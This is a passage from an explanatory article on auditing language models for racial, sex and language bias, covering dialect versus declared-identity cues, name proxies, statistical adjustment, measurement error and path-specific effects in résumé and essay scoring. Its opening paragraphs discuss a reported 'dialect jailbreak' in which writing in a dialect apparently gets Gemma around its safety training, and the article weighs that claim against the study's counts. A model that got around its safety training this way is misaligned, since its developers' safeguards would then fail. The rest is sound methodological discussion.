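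Gemma was the only model that failed to complete some of the sentences. Declaring that the user was Black instead of white raised the estimated chance of a failure by 7.5 percentage points. Writing the instruction in African American Vernacular English instead of standard English raised it by only 0.6 points. An auditor would therefore report a substantial disadvantage for Black users if they relied on declarations, but almost none if they relied on dialect.

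Haq and Saldías describe the low failure rate for dialect as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training. Their counts only partly support this. Of the 1,743 failures, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, and 38 were outright refusals. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user declared that he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English, 95 times when it was in standard English with no declaration, and 16 times when it was in Singapore English. Singapore English therefore made the model more compliant than standard English did, but African American Vernacular English did not.

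Comparing a declared Black user with a declared white user is a clean edit test because the prompts differ by a single word. Comparing a declaration with a dialect changes several things at once, since the declarations also include the user's job and a request for help, which the plain instruction lacks. No prompt contains both a declaration and a dialect, so the experiment can't show whether declaring a Black identity would matter more or less for someone who already writes in the dialect.

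Naming a group in a prompt can have a larger or smaller effect than signaling it through dialect. Earlier studies of race found that models showed little bias when a prompt named the group and more when only the dialect signaled it. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the reverse for German. They asked ten models to make decisions about two writers, one who used standard German and one who used a regional dialect such as Bavarian. One decision was which writer should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. Some prompts named the dialect, and others showed a passage written in it. The two kinds of prompt gave significantly different results in 52 of 60 comparisons, and in 88% of those, naming the dialect produced the stronger stereotype. One possible reason is that developers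 train models to avoid stereotypes about race and sex but pay little attention to regional dialects.

To check whether the models were simply reacting to text that looked wrong, Bui and colleagues also corrupted the standard German passages by randomly misspelling, deleting, inserting or replacing words. For five of the six traits they studied, the models showed more bias against real dialect than against corrupted text. Without this kind of control, auditors can't tell whether a model is responding to a dialect or to unusual spelling.

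### How coding choices change the estimate

After choosing a cue, an auditor still has to sort people or prompts into groups and decide which groups to compare. Suppose a model scores Black applicants four points lower than white applicants with the same résumé, and Asian applicants two points higher. An auditor with few applicants might merge the Black and Asian applicants into one "non-white" category. The average difference for that category would depend on its mix of applicants and would not describe how the model treats either group. It would be zero if a third of the applicants were Black and two-thirds Asian, and a one-point loss if half were Black and half Asian.

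The measured effect also depends on the reference group. Suppose that a résumé scores 73 with no name, 70 with a typical white name and 69 with a typical Black name. The Black name scores one point lower than the white name and four points lower than no name, but three of those four points come from having any name at all. The dialect test in Tonneau and colleagues has this problem because it compares requests in African American Vernacular English with requests that have no cue. LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2 classify nearly all users without a cue as white, so for them the comparison resembles one between Black and white users. GPT-5.2 usually outputs "unknown", so its comparison is between a group with a racial cue and a group with no identified race.

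Auditors who have no record of race sometimes infer it from names. In an invented example, a model scores 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. It subtracts four points for a distinctively Black name, which 300 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white applicants have. The white applicants also have more experience, worth five points on average. Within each group, names are unrelated to experience.

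| How the auditor identifies Black applicants | Gap due to names | Gap due to experience | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the race they reported | 1.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| By their names | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

With reported race, the name contributes 4 × (0.30 − 0.02), or about 1.1 points, since most Black applicants don't have a distinctive name. With race inferred from names, everyone in the "Black" group has such a name and nobody in the "white" group does, so the name contributes all four points. But the "white" group now includes 700 Black applicants. About 94% of the "Black" group and 42% of the "white" group are actually Black, so the gap due to experience shrinks to 5 × (0.94 − 0.42), or 2.6 points. The raw gap is nearly the same in both audits, but the name accounts for much more of it when race is inferred from names.

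Names also signal more than race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites experiments in which names common among Black Americans led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. If a model has learned similar associations from human writing, an edit test that swaps such a name for one common among middle-class white people changes both the race and the class that the name signals. Matching the names by class would remove the class difference, but it would also leave out the names of many poorer Black applicants, who may face the strongest response.

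Names can signal religion as well. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked language models to write profiles of people whose race the prompt either stated or implied through a name. GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people Jewish when the names implied they were white, and 46% Muslim when the names implied they were Black. Both figures differed significantly from those for prompts that stated the race. Tonneau and colleagues used lists with similar names, including Mordechai and Shlomo for white men and Mohammad and Abdul for Black men. Choosing the names most specific to a race can mean choosing names specific to a religious community, and comparing those names then tests the effects of race and religion together.

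### Can anyone change only race?

Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that a better choice of names would not fix these difficulties, because no one could change a person's race or sex while keeping everything else the same.

The counterfactual model of discrimination has a long history in discrimination law. In a passage that Phenomenal World (2019) reproduces, the computer scientist Judea Pearl supports a causal account of discrimination by citing a court's statement of the central question: would the employer have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same"? Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model is wrong because it treats race as something an experimenter could switch in otherwise identical people.

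Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this argument against causal graphs. Anyone who draws separate arrows from sex to department and from sex to admission assumes that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, which could be changed without changing the others. This assumption, called modularity, allows an auditor to hold the department fixed and measure the direct effect of sex.

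Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. A researcher might try to estimate the effect of being Catholic on some outcome while holding fixed belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and acceptance of the Pope's authority. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if every Catholic gave up Mass for another faith's services, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion. These beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, so they are not effects of a separate property called "Catholic". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this relation constitutive rather than causal.

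They make the same argument about sex. In the Berkeley case, a causal graph treats women's tendency to apply to certain departments as an effect of sex, but they argue that the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. They ask the reader to imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be unfair, but it would not be the kind of discrimination that worries people about sex, because earlobes have no social meaning. If the social meaning is what makes sex discrimination wrong, a method that strips it away to isolate "sex itself" removes what the auditor was worried about. An article in Phenomenal World extends the objection to methods that split the effect of race by causal path, since they also begin by switching race at the top of a diagram.

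An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes it to be. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, therefore propose studying how perceived race affects the person making a decision.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is socially constructed and conclude that researchers should separate it into its elements, or "sticks". Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, gives skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Sen and Wasow suggest that researchers either expose people to a racial cue and measure the response, or study how one changeable element, such as neighborhood, affects outcomes among members of the same racial group.

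The political scientist Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses the approach but doubts that it manipulates race. On this account, the approach changes the setting in which people encounter race, which seems different from changing race itself.

In a 2024 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond to the shift from studying race to studying perceived race. They imagine a prosecutor who reads that two people, one Black and one white, were both arrested in Brownsville, a mostly Black, low-income neighborhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the neighborhood expected for the Black person and surprising for the white person. Giving both files the same neighborhood therefore makes them differ in how surprising they are to the prosecutor. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, the perception of race gives the neighborhood its meaning, so the prosecutor doesn't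 perceive the two separately.

The argument applies readily to language models, whose response to a phrase depends on the words around it. Suppose a résumé with a typical white name scores 74 with a suburban address and 69 with a Brownsville address, and the same résumé with a typical Black name scores 71 and 70. Changing the name from white to Black lowers the score by three points at the suburban address and raises it by one at the Brownsville address. Both differences are cue effects, and their average depends on how many applicants have each address.

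Still, the reply works better for language models than for people. An auditor can give a model both versions of a résumé and compare the scores, whereas a prosecutor who has read one version of a file can't read the other as if for the first time. The cue effect exists whether or not race is a separable property, because it requires only that someone can replace one piece of text with another. Even a small replacement can change more than the auditor intends. The objection does undermine the step from "this name lowers the score of this résumé by three points" to "the model takes off three points for being Black".

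That step requires an account of what the name conveys and a judgment about fairness. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action, so a measured difference can't establish discrimination without a view of how the two people ought to be treated. An auditor who keeps the address fixed assumes that applicants with the same address deserve the same score. This moral assumption is often reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

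The objection is stronger against effects of the recorded attribute, because no edit can produce the résumé that a woman would have written if she had been a man. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* takes a middle position, arguing that race often doesn't meet the conditions for calling something a cause, so it is reasonable to withhold judgment about whether it is one.

An auditor can measure the effects of name, address, dialect and stated identity without deciding which of them count as part of the protected attribute. Giving a model every combination of the four would show how much each one changes the score and whether its effect depends on the others. Haq and Saldías could have done this for dialect and stated identity by including prompts in which a user both says he is Black and writes in African American Vernacular English.

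## Can statistical adjustment recover the direct effect?

Auditors often have only a file of past applicants that lists each person's score, recorded sex and a few other facts. They may be unable to run new tests because the employer has moved to a newer model or the vendor refuses. They can still try to estimate the direct effect through statistical adjustment, which means comparing the scores of men and women who are alike in the other recorded respects.

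### Regression, matching and human scores

Auditors usually use regression, fitting an equation that predicts the score from sex and the other recorded variables. The coefficient on sex is the difference between men and women with the same values of those variables. In the hospital example, the raw gap was six points against men, with three points from experience and two from the batches. If the file records experience and batch correctly, and the scores are a weighted sum, the regression gives a coefficient of −1 for being a man, which is the direct effect.

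In matching, which doesn't require an equation, the auditor pairs each man with a woman from the same batch who has the same experience, subtracts her score from his, and averages the differences. This also gives −1. Men without a counterpart drop out, so the result applies only to the men who have one.

Essays often allow a simpler comparison because human graders have already scored the same texts. One fairness criterion in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* is that a model should not score any group systematically higher or lower than human raters do. The human score stands in for the essay's quality, so the auditor doesn't have to list everything that makes one essay better than another.

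The auditor can read the result as a direct effect only under assumptions that Cheng and colleagues set out. No unrecorded factor must link the attribute to the mediator or the score, or affect both the mediator and the score. Every combination of recorded characteristics must also occur in both groups, a condition called overlap. Cheng and colleagues say that the absence of unrecorded confounders can't be verified in most observational studies. More flexible estimators, such as the one Yu and colleagues use for résumés, don't use the weighted sum but still need these assumptions.

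An auditor can at least check overlap, meaning whether each group has enough essays at each level of quality. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English, with 1,100 from speakers of each of eleven languages. Human raters had put 233 of the Japanese speakers' essays in the lowest of three bands but only 15 of the German speakers', so a comparison of the two groups' weak essays depends on those 15. If there had been none, a regression would still have produced an estimate by assuming that the pattern among better essays also held among weak ones.

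Human recruiters may respond to things nobody wrote down, but everything about an applicant that can affect a language model's score is in its input, and the auditor may have a copy. The auditor still can't hold the whole text fixed, because hardly any two résumés are identical, so there would be almost no matching applicants from different groups to compare. Holding the whole text fixed would also make the direct effect zero by definition, because the text includes any sign of the protected attribute that the model could respond to. In practice, auditors reduce each text to a few variables, and the estimate is only as good as that summary.

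### When a relevant variable is missing

Suppose the hospital's model also gives four points for a specialist certificate, which the auditor didn't record. Among applicants with the same experience, half the women and a quarter of the men have one. After adjusting for experience and batch, the auditor finds a gap of −1 + 4 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −2, twice the true direct effect. If half the men and a quarter of the women had certificates instead, the gap would be zero and the auditor would miss the bias.

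Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. (If sex itself influences who gets a certificate, −2 is the correct direct effect for a list of mediators that contains only experience. It is still wrong as an answer to whether the model marks down equally qualified men.)

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the choice of variables can matter in real data. The study covered 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. Adjusting for everything recorded before the frisk, such as the place, the suspected crime and the reasons for the stop, reduced the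 ratio to about 1.2.

It is easy to forget to adjust for the version of the language model that produced each score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared versions of the same models on student essays. All five version changes altered how severely the model graded, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school changed versions midway through the year, and a larger share of one group's essays came in after the change, the difference in severity would look like a difference between groups.

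When a regression omits a variable that affects the outcome, it attributes that variable's influence to the variables correlated with it. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine a loan clerk who sets interest rates based on salary and race and ignores zip code. A regression on salary, race and zip code recovers the clerk's rule exactly. If the analyst drops race, the regression gives zip code a coefficient that grows with its correlation with race, and someone reading the results would wrongly conclude that the clerk uses zip code.

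### When a control variable contains errors

An auditor may adjust for the right variable but measure it inaccurately. For instance, software that extracts years of experience from résumés misreads some dates, while the language model responds to what the résumé says. Adjusting for the inaccurate measurement removes only part of the indirect effect, and the rest appears in the coefficient on sex.

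We can work out how much is left in the hospital example. Take a single batch, so that the gap is α + γβ, or −1 − 3 = −4. Here α is the direct effect, γ is the 1.5 points that each year earns, and β is the men's shortfall of two years. The auditor sees recorded experience W\*, which is true experience W plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else. The reliability of the record, λ, is the share of its variance within each group that comes from true experience:

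λ = Var(W | X) / Var(W\* | X)

Within each group, the slope of the score on recorded experience is their covariance divided by the variance of recorded experience. The recording errors are unrelated to the score, so they increase the variance without changing the covariance. The slope therefore shrinks from γ to λγ. With a reliability of λ = 0.7, each recorded year appears to be worth 1.05 points instead of 1.5.

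The errors average out across each group, so the men's recorded shortfall is still two years. The regression subtracts λγβ from the gap, which leaves

coefficient on sex = α + γβ − λγβ = α + (1 − λ)γβ

The adjusted estimate equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect times one minus the reliability. In the example, it is −1 + (−3 × 0.3) = −1.9, so the auditor reports nearly twice the true bias even after adjusting for the right variable.

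The error can also hide bias. In the last column of the table, the men have two years more experience than the women instead of two years less.

| Reliability of recorded experience | Coefficient if men have 2 years less | Coefficient if men have 2 years more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.9 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 (pure noise) | −4.0 | +2.0 |

The model subtracts one point from every man's score throughout. Collecting more files would not help, because the formula gives the average result, which does not depend on sample size. The formula also requires the reliability within groups. Reliability across all applicants is usually higher, because the difference between men and women adds to the spread of true experience.

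### What happens to essay gaps after adjusting for human scores

Studies of essay grading show that human scores, when used as a control variable, have errors of their own. In a 2024 experiment described by The Hechinger Report, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organization ETS had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o gave Asian American students the highest average, so the raw scores would suggest that it favored them. But that average was 3.2, about 1.1 points below the human raters' average of 4.3. For white, Black and Hispanic students, the model's average was about 0.9 points below the human one. Compared with human scores, the model appears to mark Asian American students down more than the other groups.

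That conclusion assumes that GPT-4o used the scale as the human raters did, and it didn't. The raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, and GPT-4o gave it to three. Suppose a model adds only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from the human raters, whoever wrote the essay. The overall averages were 3.7 from the raters and 2.8 from GPT-4o. A group with a human average of 4.3 would then get 2.8 + 0.6 × ⅔, or 3.2, which is what the Asian American students got. This compression could therefore produce their larger shortfall even if the model didn't respond to ethnicity. But it would also give groups with lower human averages a smaller shortfall, so it can't fully explain equal shortfalls among white, Black and Hispanic students unless their human averages are close.

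An auditor can allow for compression by estimating how the model's scores rise with human scores, instead of subtracting one from the other. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's underlying score as a multiple of the human one plus the effects of listed features, such as text length. An auditor could add the writer's group to those features and estimate the gap that remains between groups at a given human score. But random errors in human scores, which average out when the auditor subtracts group averages, would leave part of any real difference in quality in the estimated gap. If two groups' essays truly differ by 0.6 points and the human scores have a reliability of 0.7, an unbiased model that tracks true quality point for point would still show a gap of 0.18.

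This problem is severe in Gayed's study of TOEFL essays. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, and the high band covers everything from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale. Gayed trained a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 on 480 other essays with human scores, then used it to score these essays. Within each band, the model scored essays by speakers of European languages higher than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The difference was smallest among low-band essays, at 0.21 points, and larger among medium-band essays (0.33) and high-band ones (0.30).

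These gaps may come from bias, or the essays by European-language speakers may have been better than the others in the same band. If the two groups' true averages in the high band were 4.5 and 4.2, a perfectly accurate model would produce the 0.30 gap. Gayed writes that the data can't separate the two explanations.

In his figures, German speakers had the largest share of essays in the high band, at 61%, and Japanese speakers the smallest, at 17%. Within bands, the model scored German speakers highest and Japanese and Korean speakers lowest. Across all eleven languages, the correlation between a group's share of high-band essays and its scores within bands is about 0.94. Coarse bands would produce this pattern without any bias, because groups with better essays overall probably also have better essays within each band. A model that penalizes the same features as human raters, but more heavily,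 could also produce it.

Adjustment can also make a gap larger. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score 5,592 student essays and, in a separate session, guess whether each writer was a native speaker of English. They measured how much language background accounted for the difference between the model's scores and human scores. Among writers whose background the model guessed correctly, this measure was 0.055, and it rose to 0.093 when they also held the human score fixed. Neither figure was statistically significant among the other writers, and neither gender figure was significant in either group.

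On one of the six essay topics, adjustment had the opposite effect. Among writers whose background the model failed to identify, the index was 0.080 and significant before the team held the human score fixed, but it was not significant afterward. This result is fragile because only 32 of the 760 writers on that topic were non-native speakers.

Even without any bias, human and model scores agree only moderately. Sunkavalli found correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so the human scores accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the models' scores. The rest could be error by the model, error by the human raters or reasonable disagreement. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) points out that these are hard to separate when each essay has a single human score. If a second person scored some of the essays, the auditor could estimate how reliable the human scores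 are.

### A causal comparison of human and model labels

Another option is to run the same causal analysis on human and model judgments and compare the estimated effects. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) did this for 1,265 news articles, though not for a protected attribute. It examined whether an article's tone toward a topic affects whether a reader labels it left, center or right. The labels came from human experts, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, both as released and after further training on expert labels. The articles and the measured tone were the same for every set of labels.

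Chatterjee used double machine learning, which predicts both the tone and the label from an article's topics, then estimates how the unpredicted variation in tone relates to the unpredicted variation in the label. A more positive tone toward foreign affairs moved the further-trained model's labels about a tenth of a category to the left. The total effect was −0.108, of which −0.105 was direct and almost none passed through the mediator, the article's tone toward the Trump presidency. This was the only set of labels with a significant direct effect, and it also agreed best with the experts. So a model can reproduce human labels fairly well and still give tone a different weight than human labelers do.

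The contrast with the experts is weaker than it sounds. The mediation analysis used only 335 articles, and the estimate for the experts had the same sign as the model's. In a broader analysis of foreign affairs, the effect was −0.014 for the experts and −0.013 for the further-trained model, but only the model's was statistically significant. Chatterjee acknowledges the low statistical power. The analysis also leaves out each article's outlet, author and date, any of which could affect both tone and label. Llama measured the tone, and nobody checked its measurements against human ratings.

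### When the control variable is a product of bias

Comparing a model with human raters measures only how the model's bias differs from theirs. If the raters take 0.3 points off essays by non-native speakers for reasons unrelated to quality, and the model does the same, an auditor who subtracts human scores from model scores will cancel out the penalty and find no bias.

| Points the model takes off non-native speakers | Gap after subtracting human scores | What the auditor concludes |
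|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | The model favors non-native speakers |
| 0.3 | 0 | The model is fair |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | The model has a small bias against them |

The only unbiased model in the table appears to need correction. A model and human raters could realistically share a bias, because developers often train grading models on human scores, as Gayed did. If the raters of the training essays and the raters of the test essays have the same prejudice, comparing the model's scores with the human scores cancels it out. Maia Polo and colleagues also note that a gap between a model and human raters may reflect a bias in the humans.

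Other controls can also hide discrimination by holding the wrong thing fixed. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Their main example is the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 began to require a high school diploma for promotion. This excluded most of its Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with performing the jobs and that the requirement was illegal. A regression that compared Black and white employees with the same education would have shown a smaller racial gap in promotions, or none, because it would have held fixed the requirement at issue.

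Whether such a regression is wrong depends on the question it is meant to answer. Jung and colleagues built an artificial set of police stops in which the decision to frisk never depended on race. A regression with every recorded variable found almost no racial gap, which was correct for disparate treatment. But among pedestrians equally likely to carry a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. Officers were responding to factors that were more common among Black and Hispanic pedestrians but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon.

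Jung and colleagues propose adjusting for risk alone. They use all the recorded variables to estimate how likely each person is to carry a weapon, then compare people with the same estimated risk. In the real police records, this gave substantially larger racial gaps than adjusting for every variable. An employer could do the same with predicted job performance, so that a diploma would count only as far as it predicts good work. But performance is measured only for people the employer hired, and often by managers. If the managers rate women too low, the adjustment carries their bias into the audit.

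Comparing outcomes directly seems to avoid the need to choose controls, but it can suggest a double standard where none exists. If approved minority applicants repay their loans more often than approved white applicants, the bank seems to hold minorities to a higher standard. In a counterexample from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank approves anyone whose chance is above 90%. Approved Black applicants repay more often, even though the bank applies the same standard to everyone.

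### When an earlier decision selected the sample

Many datasets contain only people who got past an earlier stage. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are strong candidates and half are average. A recruiter advances all the men but only the strong women. A language model then scores the remaining applicants. It gives strong candidates 80 and average ones 70, then subtracts three points from each woman's score.

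The men average 75 and the women 77. An auditor who has only these scores would report a two-point advantage for women, although the model marks every woman down by three points. Comparing strong women with strong men would reveal this penalty, but only if the file records who is strong. Average women can't be compared with average men, because the recruiter removed all the average women.

Police records have the same structure, since they contain only people whom officers stopped. If officers stop Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, the Black pedestrians in the records will be less suspicious on average than the white ones. Equal frisk rates could then hide a lower threshold for frisking Black pedestrians. Jung and colleagues estimated that 2.7% of white pedestrians in the New York records were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black pedestrians. A lower threshold for stopping Black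 pedestrians would produce such a difference, but so could differences in where police patrol. Adjusting for risk makes the frisks more comparable, but it can't show how officers treated the people they saw and didn't stop.

Auditors can create selection by splitting the data on something that depends on the text. Yang and colleagues did this when they separated writers by whether GPT-4o guessed their language background correctly. Among the correct guesses, the comparison is between native speakers who write like native speakers and non-native speakers who don't. Most of the other guesses were wrong rather than "uncertain", so the comparison in that group is largely between native speakers who seem non-native and non-native speakers who seem native. A model whose scores depended only on the writing, and not on recognizing the writer's background, would probably still show a larger gap in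 the first group.

Grabowicz and colleagues warn that adjusting for something the score influenced, such as whether a recruiter called the applicant, can create a false gap. The union records in the earlier hiring example created one in the same way.

### What sensitivity analysis can rescue

A sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the hospital example, the adjusted gap is −1.9, and the auditor might worry about an unrecorded certificate worth five points. The certificate would explain the whole gap if, among men and women with the same recorded experience, the share holding it were 38 percentage points lower for men, since 5 × 0.38 = 1.9. Someone who knows the profession can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

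Measurement error allows a similar calculation. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

direct effect = (adjusted gap − (1 − λ) × unadjusted gap) / λ

With an adjusted gap of −1.9 and an unadjusted gap of −4, the direct effect is about −1.4 if the reliability is 0.8, −1 if it is 0.7, −0.5 if it is 0.6 and zero if it is about 0.53. The auditor can narrow this range by reading a few hundred of the résumés and comparing the true years of experience with the recorded ones. Auditors of human decisions can rarely do this, because they can't recover everything the decision-maker knew.

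Jung and colleagues use a more general method for the police stops. They imagine a hidden yes-or-no factor, such as a suspicious answer to an officer's question, and vary how common it is, how much it raises the chance of a frisk and how much it raises the chance that the person has a weapon. They recalculate the racial gap for each combination and report that their finding appears to hold even with substantial hidden confounding. They can't determine the true values from the data, so the strength of that conclusion depends on whether they tried a wide enough range.

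Cheng and colleagues instead try to reconstruct hidden confounders with a neural network, using recorded variables that partly reflect them, such as a person's job type and zip code. The auditor no longer has to assume that every confounder was recorded, but must assume that the recorded variables contain enough information about the missing ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is a weak basis for conclusive causal claims.

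These methods help least when the control is biased or the sample is selected. An auditor can assume that human raters took 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 points off essays by non-native speakers and recalculate the model's bias each time, but the scores fit each assumption equally well. The recruiter's file contains no average women, so any estimate of the score one would have received depends entirely on the auditor's assumptions. If the employer still has the rejected résumés and the model is still available, scoring them would supply the missing data.

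## What appears when résumé score gaps are split by causal path?

Statistical adjustment fails when an auditor's data lacks a variable, records it badly or leaves out some of the applicants. Yu and colleagues avoid most of these problems by inventing the applicants. They know each applicant's sex, race, age, education, experience, name and state, and the rules that turned those facts into a résumé, so they can try to divide the effect of sex on the score among several causal paths. The rules also determine what one of the results must be, so the researchers can check their method against it.

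### Building applicants from survey data

Datasets of real résumés rarely record applicants' sex or race, for privacy reasons, so many earlier studies assigned names to résumés at random. Random assignment works well for measuring how a model responds to a name, but it breaks the link between sex and the rest of the résumé. The indirect effect through experience is then zero for any model, so these studies can't show how much of the score gap in a realistic applicant pool comes from qualifications.

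Yu and colleagues combined four sources to keep that link:

- The 2023 American Community Survey, a large survey by the Census Bureau, supplied each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education. The team sampled employed people aged 18 to 44 in five occupations, which it picked at random from the twenty with the most respondents.
- The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows American households over time, supplied the relationship between these characteristics and years of work experience. The team trained a model to predict experience and then drew each applicant's years at random around the prediction.
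- Social Security records supplied first names, which the team drew according to sex and age.
- Census tables supplied surnames, which the team drew according to race.

Fixed rules then turned each profile into text. They gave applicants with less than three years of experience one past job, and those with more than ten years up to four. They calculated the graduation date from age and degree, and took schools, employers and job duties from lists of invented ones. The finished set has 17,632 nurses, 16,188 schoolteachers, 13,370 software developers, 7,784 accountants and 5,910 construction laborers.

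The profiles preserve only some real relationships. First names depend on sex and age but not on race, so a first name used mostly by Black Americans is as likely to go to a white applicant as to a Black applicant of the same age and sex. Only the surname and the state can signal race. Real résumés contain many more clues. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring systems, lists schools, employers, language and career gaps among details that can act as proxies. The schools and employers in these résumés are invented and carry no such information.

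### Qualifications and proxies

Yu and colleagues divide the mediators into qualifications (education and years of experience) and proxies (name and state). They do this because an employer can sometimes defend a gap that comes from qualifications, but not one that comes from proxies.

In an invented example, we set every applicant's sex to male and vary only the two sets of mediators.

| Qualifications | Name and state | Average score |
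|---|---|---|
| As for women | As for women | 71 |
| As for men | As for women | 74 |
| As for women | As for men | 72 |
| As for men | As for men | 77 |

The indirect effect is 77 − 71, or six points. If we change the qualifications first, they add three points and the proxies then add another three. If we change the proxies first, they add one point and the qualifications then add five. The model gives two extra points when men's qualifications appear together with men's names, and we attribute those points to whichever set we change last.

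Neither order is more correct, so Yu and colleagues average them. Write S(q, p) for the average score when sex is male, with q = 1 if the qualifications are as for men and p = 1 if the proxies are as for men. Then

- Effect through qualifications = ½[S(1,0) − S(0,0)] + ½[S(1,1) − S(0,1)]
- Effect through proxies = ½[S(0,1) − S(0,0)] + ½[S(1,1) − S(1,0)]

Here these come to four points and two points. They always add up to S(1,1) − S(0,0), which is the natural indirect effect. (The full definition also allows one set to influence the other, as when the state where someone lives affects their education.)

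If a year of experience raises a model's score more under a man's name, the averaging counts half of that extra increase as an effect of qualifications, although it depends on the name.

### Estimating the scores of hybrid applicants

Three of the four averages in the table describe hybrids, such as men with women's names, so they aren't simple averages of any group in the data. The team estimates them with a doubly robust estimator. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used nearly the same method on hospital records. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for dark-skinned patients. Zhang and colleagues found that the path through these readings barely changed how often Black patients went on a ventilator but lengthened their time on it by 2.3 hours in one dataset and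 7.4 in another.

For men with women's qualifications and women's proxies, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. Divide the résumés at random into five parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other four parts, fit a model that predicts the score from sex, race, age, qualifications and proxies. Use it to predict what women's profiles would score if the sex were male.
3. On the same four parts, estimate the probability that an applicant with given characteristics is a man. Use these probabilities to give more weight to men whose profiles resemble women's.
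4. In the part set aside, compare the men's actual scores with their predicted scores and average the errors using those weights. Add this average to the predictions from step 2. If the predictions are two points too low for men who resemble women, this adds two points.
5. Repeat for each of the five parts and average the results.

The method is called doubly robust because the remaining bias in the estimate depends on the product of the errors in steps 2 and 3, so it is small if either model is accurate. The team repeated the procedure on 500 resampled datasets to get 95% confidence intervals and called an effect significant if its interval excluded zero.

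### The counts

Four models scored the résumés as text: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Four vision models scored images of the résumés, once with a photo of the applicant and once without: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite again. Yu and colleagues compared men with women, and white applicants with all others. Four models per format, five occupations, three formats and two attributes make 120 cases. In 80 of them, the résumé has no photo and doesn't state the applicant's sex or race.

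| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although nothing states the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving no significant total effect | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications alone | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies alone | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The counts add up to 120 only by coincidence, because the patterns overlap. GPT-4o mini's scores for software developers fit three of them. Men gained 1.6 points through qualifications, lost 0.8 through proxies and lost 0.9 through the estimated direct effect. The total effect was close to zero, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have missed all three effects.

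These results are a good reason to split a gap into its parts, but they don't show that most gaps are free of direct bias, since qualifications were the only significant path in few cases. Four more cases fit the team's stated definition of that pattern but aren't labeled that way in the published results, apparently because the combined indirect effect wasn't significant. With thousands of résumés, even a small effect can be significant. Of the 49 direct effects, 24 are smaller than half a point on the 100-point scale.

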